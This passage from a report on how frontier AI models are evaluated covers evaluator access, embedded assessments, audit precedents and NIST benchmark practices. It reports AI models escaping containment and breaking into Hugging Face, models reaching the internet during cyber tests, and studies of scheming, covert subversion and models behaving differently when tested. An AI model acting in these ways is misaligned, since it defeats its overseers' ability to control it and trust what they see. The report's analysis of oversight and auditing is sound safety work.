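The three scores would be close on a test of office work, which rarely triggers the filter. On a test of biology or computer security, they could differ enough to look like scores from three different models. The filter also doesn't stop tasks at random. If it stops the hardest ones, leaving them out would make the main model look better than it is.

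The score with fallback is the right one for customers, because they will get the same mixture of answers. The label is accurate, but reporting the share of rerouted tasks next to it would be more informative. The developer can also make the filter stricter or looser without changing the model's name, so a score from June may no longer describe the service customers use in December, even if the weights are the same.

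### NIST's blind tests

Under NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), launched in July 2026, a public body controls both the questions and the grading. A lab therefore can't train on the questions or choose a more flattering way to score the answers, as it can when it runs its own tests.

Keeping questions secret is harder when the model runs on its developer's servers. In NIST's long-running tests of face recognition, companies hand over their software and NIST runs it on its own machines. A lab would take a much greater risk by handing over a frontier model's weights, because they may be its most valuable property. If NIST used the lab's API instead, the questions would pass through the lab's computers, and NIST would have to change them regularly or trust the lab not to keep them.

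The programme's first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A good result on them may help a research laboratory or an emergency service choose a model, but it can't confirm an AI developer's claims about coding, office work or general reasoning. Taking part is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. Epoch and Artificial Analysis can test any model on sale without asking its developer to volunteer.

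## Evaluators who test models before release

Since outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, the developer largely sets the terms. METR and Apollo Research test for dangerous autonomy and deception, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. The UK's AISI and the US centre CAISI (now CAISSI) test unreleased models for their governments.

METR lists 15 reports on AI models since 2023. It produced 12 in partnership with the models' developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three cover open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models from China. The list has no report on a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although xAI has given METR access and tokens. A developer can avoid the risk of a bad report from evaluators before launch by not inviting them in.

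### What evaluators receive, and for how long

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers and sometimes the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further. Evaluators often get only black-box access, which makes it easier to miss a dangerous capability.

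It also matters which version of the model evaluators get. For o3 in 2025, OpenAI gave outside evaluators early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during development) as well as the final candidates for release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Checkpoints let an evaluator see whether a behaviour appeared or disappeared during development. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that compared the model with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models.

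SecureBio asks for two versions of a model, one as close as possible to what customers will get and one without safety filters or safety training. It says in its reports which versions it received and whether the access was sufficient.

Testing models without safeguards can cause problems. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had accessed the public internet during cyber evaluations by outsiders. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and had switched off the filters that block hacking requests. Irregular, a security company, had meant to keep its tests isolated. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to control how outsiders test models without safeguards. They also worry about leaked trade secrets and the staff time needed for supervision, though Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these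 risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

Time is often the tightest limit. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators generally still get days rather than weeks. A few days may be enough to run existing tests, but an evaluator who sees something odd on the fourth day has little time to reproduce it, rule out a fault in the harness or design a better test.

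The results can appear in the developer's system card, in the evaluator's own report, or in both. The developer decides what goes into the card, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside findings "where possible and relevant". SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, so that readers don't see its findings out of context. It first shows a draft to the developer, who can point out confidential business information but can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and says whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

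To guard against contamination, SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, forbids them to train on its questions, and regularly compares models' scores with their scores on a holdout set that it shares with nobody.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers, two of them METR employees, to investigate the accident, and they worked under constraints similar to those in routine tests. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had only two days on site at first. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

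In its report, published in August, the team said it had too much material to read and had delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said researchers lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together, as they did in this attack.

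Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concluded that this wasn't "exactly a complete study". The team acknowledged this, and its report is more useful for describing its own weak points. Six days was very little time for three people to investigate an attack by many agents. More time would have helped with the reading, but not with the lack of good methods for studying groups of agents.

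### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by a research centre at Harvard University, is an attempt to count the responses. Stephen Casper and his co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The researchers then narrowed these down:

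| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings without a specific documented response from the company | 154 (86%) |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and credit the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings received such a response. The researchers found that governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy to some extent, but only one case involved binding action.

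Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the warnings, because the study counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without saying who found the fault. If companies had dealt with half of the 154 findings in either of these ways, they would have acted on 57% of the total rather than 14%. The study can't distinguish such fixes from ignored warnings, and its conclusion covers only the public evidence.

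This problem may be worse for tests before release. If an evaluator reports a weakness and the developer fixes it before launch, the public may never hear about the weakness or the fix. The study also includes academic reports, many of which probably concern models that were already on sale, so the 86% isn't an estimate for pre-release testing alone.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits work by CAISI and AISI with "concrete improvements in our systems". That statement wouldn't count as a response in the Belfer study, because it doesn't connect a finding to a particular change. Companies could settle much of the question of whether such tests make a difference by publishing a short list after each engagement of every serious finding and what they did about it. They could withhold details that would help attackers until they had fixed the weakness.

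### Who pays the evaluators

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, according to CNBC (2026). That is about five times its $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, but donors may pay the commitments over several years, so METR's annual income may not have grown by as much. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the labs it examines employ thousands.

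METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, and it took none from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review. It does accept free access and tokens from developers, which it also uses for research and engineering, but this is a much weaker tie than a fee.

Others do take money from the companies they test. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses publicly whether they paid. Payment may not depend on the result. Anthropic is paying Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said in its announcement that the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement, and that in the long term the money should come from governments or a common pool.

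Fear of losing a lab's business or access may already affect what evaluators say. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

The same article compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. A lab that can choose its evaluator can do the same. Pooled funding would stop a lab from cutting an evaluator's income, but the lab could still refuse to give that evaluator access. Evaluators would be independent only if someone other than the lab controlled both their funding and the choice of evaluator.

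### From visits to embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a longer period and can examine how the company trains, monitors and uses its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final checkpoint test too late, because a model can do damage while the company is using it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and an evaluator can't learn that from the model's answers. A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour.

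Apollo points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before the final checkpoint. This supports its argument, though Apollo was also preparing to offer such evaluations.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that:

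- evaluators keep full editorial control, have no significant other business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings
- each company embed several organisations with different expertise
- evaluators be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board
- companies not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions
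- evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data

The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Casper, of the Belfer study. Some signatories, such as the chief executives of Transluce and Vals AI, run organisations that test models and could gain work from the proposal. The conditions are demanding, but most would be familiar to auditors in other fields.

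In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

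The two accounts may describe the same events, if the information at issue was what the employees told the evaluators. Outsiders can't judge whether the employees broke a reasonable rule without knowing what they shared. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, the dismissals have made an embedded evaluator's job harder, whatever the reason for them.

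### The first contracts

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire:

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Four months |
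| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records | – |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts of past runs | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | – |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts.)

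Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. It pays for computing but not for their work. The staff can read the models' raw reasoning, which customers normally can't see, and can ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

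The public will see less because OpenAI can ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be removed, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true statement by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

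Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

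OpenAI's terms meet some of the letter's conditions. OpenAI chose several organisations, and Transluce has editorial control, takes no fee and can contact a board committee directly. But the ban on publishing results about internal models goes well beyond the short redaction process the letter would allow. The access also falls short, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

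Goodfire fits the description of an independent evaluator least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, which may make OpenAI's models safer without the public learning much about them.

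The pilot is still better than a few days with a finished model. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so it can't report on the full period until mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment using broader access. Anthropic has said less about its terms. By October it had hired Faculty and was discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would fund their own work.

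### What an embedded evaluator must be able to do

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is named for a distinction that matters under these contracts. An evaluator may spend months in a company's offices without learning anything that supports the company's claims. One can test this idea by taking a specific claim and asking what would count as evidence for it.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make. One is that its models never attempted subversion during internal use, meaning that they never tried to undermine the company's methods for aligning or controlling them. Suppose the models have carried out 10 million work sessions inside the company. An evaluator examines n of them, picked at random, and finds no subversion. If the evaluator's method recognises a share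 s of real cases, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / (n × s)

With 10,000 sessions and a perfect method, the limit is 0.03%, or 3,000 of the 10 million sessions. If the method recognises only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6,000 sessions. The evaluator has good evidence that subversion is rare but cannot rule out thousands of cases.

The calculation also requires a random sample. If the company chooses the 10,000 sessions, or leaves out a team whose work is too sensitive, the result gives no limit for the sessions outside the sample. An embedded evaluator therefore needs a complete list of where the models have been running and the right to choose which records to open. METR will be able to set its own priorities only within the training run that OpenAI has selected, so it can draw a conclusion about that run but not about OpenAI's training in general.

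The evaluator also has to know how reliable the method is. The Hugging Face team had AI agents read material that people had no time to read, and the agents often made mistakes. One solution is to plant known examples of misbehaviour among the records and count how many the method finds. If it finds 40 of 50, s is about 0.8, at least for misbehaviour like the planted examples. The true value could be lower if a model hides its intentions more skilfully than the people who wrote the examples did.

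Employees can tell evaluators about problems that the records leave out. An engineer may know that a monitor was switched off for a week, or that colleagues stopped reading its alerts. Von Arx says that talking with employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators are less likely to hear about these problems if they can approach only employees the company has selected, and employees who fear dismissal may not mention them.

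Finally, the evaluator must be able to publish a bad result, or readers can't learn anything from a good one. If an evaluator could publish "we found no subversion" but not that it had found some, the public's only sign of a problem would be that the evaluator published nothing. Transluce's terms remove even that sign for internal models. It will examine at least one but can't publish the results either way, so readers shouldn't be reassured if its report doesn't mention a problem there.

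## The case for and against moving measurement outside the labs

OpenAI's embedded evaluators will study how its models behave and how it monitors them. Developers still run most of the tests behind their launch tables themselves, and some critics want outsiders to take over that work too. Their argument has four premises:

1. Labs gain from high scores.
2. Labs choose the conditions of their own tests.
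3. Readers can't tell how much those choices affected the scores.
4. Other industries had the same problem and solved it by letting outsiders do the measuring.

Labs gain from high scores on tests that help sell a product, and from low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their tests or approve a model early.

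The evidence is strongest for the claim about test conditions. Labs ran SWE-bench Verified in different ways, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness.

How well readers can check a lab's reported score depends on the test and the timing. Anyone can check reported scores on GPQA-Diamond, and they closely match independent ones. Readers are much less able to check an agent test that used an unpublished harness, or any score on launch day, when most of the news coverage appears.

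The case for outside measurement doesn't depend on labs cheating, because buyers can't compare two honest labs' scores if the labs use different harnesses. None of the evidence above establishes that labs cheat.

Only some industries have solved this problem by moving measurement outside the company. For many products sold in the EU, manufacturers declare that their own products meet the safety rules. They must test against common standards, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility, while the authorities make spot checks. Only high-risk products need an outside assessor. Self-certification has also failed badly at Boeing, which certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself before two crashes killed 346 people. Critics of the labs most often cite two better precedents, crash tests and financial audits.

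### Crash tests

Until 1997, European car makers only had to pass legal crash tests, and buyers never saw the results. Then the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), whose backers included the British and Swedish governments, published ratings for seven small cars. The best two earned three stars out of four. The Rover 100 earned one and disappeared from sale a few months later, according to the AA, a British motoring organisation. Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months after manufacturers had said that was impossible, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017). By 2017, nine in ten cars sold in Europe had a rating.

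The ratings also predicted safety in real crashes. The European Commission reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. Few AI benchmarks have comparable evidence that a higher score means better results in real use.

Manufacturers did much less to protect pedestrians. When the Commission wrote its account, about a decade into the programme, only one car had earned four stars for pedestrian protection and fewer than 7% had earned three. The Commission expected improvement only from new legislation. Buyers probably cared more about their own safety than about pedestrians' safety. If AI customers are similar, voluntary ratings could improve the reporting of coding scores but do little about misuse, which mostly harms other people.

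Euro NCAP is voluntary, but a manufacturer can't prevent a test. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* explains that the programme can buy cars anonymously from dealers. Manufacturers often pay for tests of their own models, but Euro NCAP rules prevent a manufacturer that takes over sponsorship of a test from changing the laboratory. If the result isn't published within three months of the first deliveries, the car on sale becomes eligible for testing anyway. Similar rules would let an AI lab pay for a test without choosing the tester or withholding a bad result.

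The programme has also changed its methods openly. It added a fifth star, and in 2009 it divided the assessment into four categories, according to SWOV, a Dutch road-safety institute. The programme makes clear that ratings from different periods aren't comparable.

The timetable is harder to copy. Three months is a small part of a car's time on the market, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, so a rating that took three months would have described an outdated model. Training to the test is also a bigger problem for AI. A car designed to do well in a crash test will usually protect people in similar crashes, but a model that has memorised the fix for one bug may be no better at fixing others.

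### Financial audits

Financial audits are a precedent for a more modest change than moving measurement outside the labs. A company prepares its own accounts under common rules, and an outside auditor checks them. The United States developed such rules after the Great Depression exposed misleading accounts. In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other scandals, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors. In the AI equivalent, labs would keep running their own tests, but under common rules, and an outside auditor would inspect the logs and repeat a sample of the tests.

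Rules for running and reporting benchmarks have to be set before outside audits begin. Without them, an auditor can confirm that a lab averaged five trials and left out 23 tasks, but can't judge whether it should have.

Enron paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen therefore audited work it had helped design. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

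The reforms after Enron reduced the conflict of interest created by auditors' consulting work, but companies still paid their auditors. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking in audits. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. An audit of AI scores would probably be good at catching careless or inconsistent reporting, but less good at catching a lab determined to mislead.

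Auditors could find it even harder to stay independent in AI than in other fields, where rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least ten of them to stay within 10%. Because so few companies develop frontier models, an auditor would have to also take on other kinds of work or accept a higher limit.

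Financial accounts also cover a fixed period, while a developer can change a model or its safety filter overnight. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically after a material change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

### Outside tests before launch

The most direct proposal is for an outside organisation to produce every score that a lab reports at launch. The lab would provide a nearly final model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The tester would run them with a standard harness and, if the lab wished, also with the lab's own, then publish all the results on launch day. Labs could also give the tester their private tests to run on competitors' models without revealing the questions.

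One objection to outside measurement is that evaluators may get weaker performance from a model than the lab that built it would. Testing the model with both the lab's harness and the evaluator's, much as ARC Prize did with Astra, largely addresses this for product scores. The lab could still tune its own harness to the test, but a large gap between the two results would at least alert readers to that possibility.

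The objection is stronger for safety tests, where poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Labs should keep running these tests themselves, and release decisions should rely on the higher estimate of danger. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, also says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Its report on such assessments excludes general performance tests, so it doesn't cover who should produce the scores in a launch table.

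Under the proposal, a lab that chooses the tests can leave out those it expects to do badly on. A fixed core of tests for every new model would prevent this, as long as the tester also published which of them a lab had declined.

Outside testing would also need money and people. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on one benchmark, at six effort levels with two harnesses, cost about $357,000 in total. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum says few experts know both a dangerous field and how to draw out a model's abilities.

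However, most launch scores come from existing benchmarks, and running those requires computing power more than rare expertise. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI already run many of them. Demand for safety certificates on consumer products eventually produced a large industry of testing laboratories. The shortage of experts is therefore a good reason to begin by moving only the few scores that readers rely on most, but it doesn't justify leaving every score with the labs.

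Labs also worry about security. For an ordinary benchmark, the tester needs only API access, so the lab can keep the weights on its own servers. The main risk is that news of the model leaks a week early, and a confidentiality agreement can reduce that risk. Deeper investigations put more valuable secrets at risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored company computers. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried software designed to protect both the model and the test, but so far only on small systems that customers don't use.

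The model that customers get may differ from the one the outsider tested, as happened with Llama 4 on Arena. Euro NCAP tests only cars from normal production, sometimes picked at random at the factory. Its *The Car Selection Explained* says that a result is invalid if any evidence casts doubt on whether the car came from normal production. A tester of AI models could rerun some of the tests after release and withdraw the score if the results differed too much.

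Random variation limits how small a difference the tester could detect. In the invented benchmark of 200 bugs, the difference between two single runs of an unchanged model has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so only a change of more than about 4.5 points would be good evidence of a different model. Running four trials per bug both before and after release would lower this threshold to about 2.2 points. The check would catch a substitution like Meta's if it affected the score enough, but could miss a small change to a safety filter.

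### Common methods and a common fund

Labs could make their scores more comparable without an outside tester by agreeing on how to run public benchmarks. They would then retest their current and older models and sign a joint report. This would be quick and cheap, and it wouldn't expose secrets to outsiders. But each lab could still run a test several times and report the best result, so the agreement would work better with spot checks, as in the EU's product safety system.

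Other proposals are meant to stop labs from controlling testers' income. Koivula and Tlaie want each leading AI company to pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Their plan is for risk assessments, but a similar fund could pay for ordinary benchmark runs.

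A common fund wouldn't guarantee access to unreleased models, and companies could stop contributing if they disliked the results. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, regulators or business customers, but recommend none of these because there is little evidence about which works best. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk, but less reason to care whether a coding score is right.

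### How much an audit can establish

Audits vary in how far they rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, with very rough estimates of cost:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal information | Differences between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
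| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, internal documents and staff | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | All models, and any system or decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

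The level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high confidence from a level 3 audit that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January they considered only level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Several of them have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

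The levels are for audits of a company's safety and security, but they also help show what an outside check of a benchmark score could establish. A tester with a week of API access would get an independent score but wouldn't learn how many versions the lab had tried on the same benchmark before choosing one. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests and can detect selective reporting of good results. The auditor also checks that the model it examined is the one in use.

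### One tester or several

Labs already train to some extent for popular benchmarks and arenas, and they would have an even stronger reason to train for a single official test that decided large contracts. Keeping the questions secret would help, provided outside experts could check them for errors. The tester could also use the same questions for every model released in one quarter and replace them in the next. It would then have to rerun some older models on the new questions to measure how much AI had improved.

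Using several testers would make it harder for a lab to prepare for all of them and would limit the damage from mistakes. If FrontierMath had been the only official mathematics test, the errors in 42% of its problems would have affected every official score in the subject. Brundage and colleagues add that governments struggle to recruit enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that no single institution should control all the oversight. They favour private auditors under a public overseer modelled on the PCAOB.

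Competition among outside testers can lower standards if they win the labs' business by being lenient. An overseer could remove testers who do poor work and help labs that want a good tester but don't know whom to trust. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there was no clear framework for judging which evaluators were trustworthy and in what areas.

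Competition is more likely to reward accuracy if a common fund or an overseer assigns the work than if labs choose their own testers.

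## Standards for running and reporting evaluations

An auditor needs agreed rules to check a lab's score against, and several organisations have started to write them. NIST and an international network of government institutes give advice on running tests. STREAM (a checklist for researchers and labs) and a playbook from OpenAI deal mainly with what to report. AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators' conduct when they test a company's model.

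### NIST's draft practices

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is a draft from January 2026. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI. It has nine practices in three stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Define what the evaluation is for; choose benchmarks that fit |
| Running the test | Design the procedure; write the code; run it and track the results; look for bugs |
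| Results | Analyse the statistics; share details and data; make only qualified claims |

According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), evaluators in the first stage write down whether each benchmark measures the skill they care about directly or is only a proxy for it. A law firm that picks a model by its score on a general-knowledge exam would have to record that the exam is a proxy for legal work. Smith adds that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and less suitable for subjective work or work that people and models do together.

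The draft has four principles for designing the procedure: comparability between models, similarity to real use, cost control and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation). These principles can conflict. For example, giving every model the same prompt makes the scores easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model may fail to show what another can do. NIST lets evaluators settle such conflicts according to their objective, so two evaluators could follow the draft and publish different scores for the same model.

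The advice on results would be a bigger change for labs. NIST recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and suggests reporting results for individual questions as well as averages. With those, readers could make the paired comparisons that launch tables don't allow. NIST also describes the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. (Its separate report AI 800-3 covers the statistical methods.)

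Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version, and the international network still cited the draft in July.

### What the commenters wanted

The Princeton researchers behind *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* object that the draft is mostly about accuracy, although NIST's own risk management framework treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI. They want evaluators to measure four more properties:

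- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result each time
- robustness to rewording and technical faults
- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much damage its failures do

Two agents that each fail 10% of the time have the same accuracy, even if one fails by saving files in the wrong format and the other by deleting databases. Researchers found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. A company that replaces an agent with a more accurate one can't assume that the new agent will be more reliable.

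This is a strong criticism of how people test agents, but the remedy is expensive. At the researchers' five runs per task, testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort with the Standard harness would have cost about $130,000 instead of $26,000, not counting runs with reworded instructions. Repeated runs also don't help with faulty answer keys, which distort some measures of reliability more than accuracy. For example, if the key marks a confident, correct answer wrong, the agent will look overconfident.

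The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-society groups were more concerned about what evaluators choose to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on its own test of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different houses because of race. NFHA found that a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if its objectives leave them out. NFHA staff also had to read the raw data to find invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

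The groups want NIST to require tests for discrimination when AI is used in areas such as housing, lending and employment. NIST could recommend such tests, but it can't require them through voluntary guidance.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event and gives no advice on how often to repeat a test or what should trigger a new one. This is a gap for models that change after release. The Box Commons is a little-known organisation that has an interest in certifying AI agents.

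### The international network's guide

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and is meant for third-party evaluators. The network's members completed it around the time they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

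Its most specific advice is about tuning. An evaluator who tries many prompts on a benchmark and reports the best score on the same questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

1. An exploratory set of 2 to 5 questions, to see how the model behaves.
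2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, to try out prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished.

This removes the bias but makes the score less precise. In the invented benchmark of 200 software bugs, an evaluation set of 50 would raise the standard error of a 70% score from 3.2 points to 6.5. The Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and the number of questions in the tuning set matters more. A tester with a small benchmark might be better off tuning on similar tasks from elsewhere and keeping all 200 for the final score.

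The Network also says that evaluators comparing models should always score the models' answers in the same way, but may prompt each model differently if they want to measure the best it can do. A lab could therefore use its own harness, as long as its scoring rule was no more generous than its competitors'.

The advice on faulty hosting is weaker. To check the hosting, evaluators should try the exploratory questions and investigate if the results differ substantially from the developer's reported score. Five questions will reveal only a serious fault. If a model normally solves 80% of tasks but a bad set-up reduces this to 60%, the model will still get at least three of the five right about two times in three. The check could also pull independent scores towards the developer's, because testers who look for mistakes only when their score differs from the developer's will miss mistakes that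 make the two scores agree.

The guide describes preregistration as best practice, which means evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model. A lab that did this couldn't easily rerun a test until the score improved, because its plan would state how many runs it intended. Evaluators should also keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final, so that an auditor could count the attempts.

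But the guide doesn't cover agents in depth, and it leaves out tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave. It would therefore apply well to GPQA-Diamond, which labs are dropping, but only partly to the coding and computer-use tests that have replaced it. AISI says the members' next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

### STREAM and the 2025 reports

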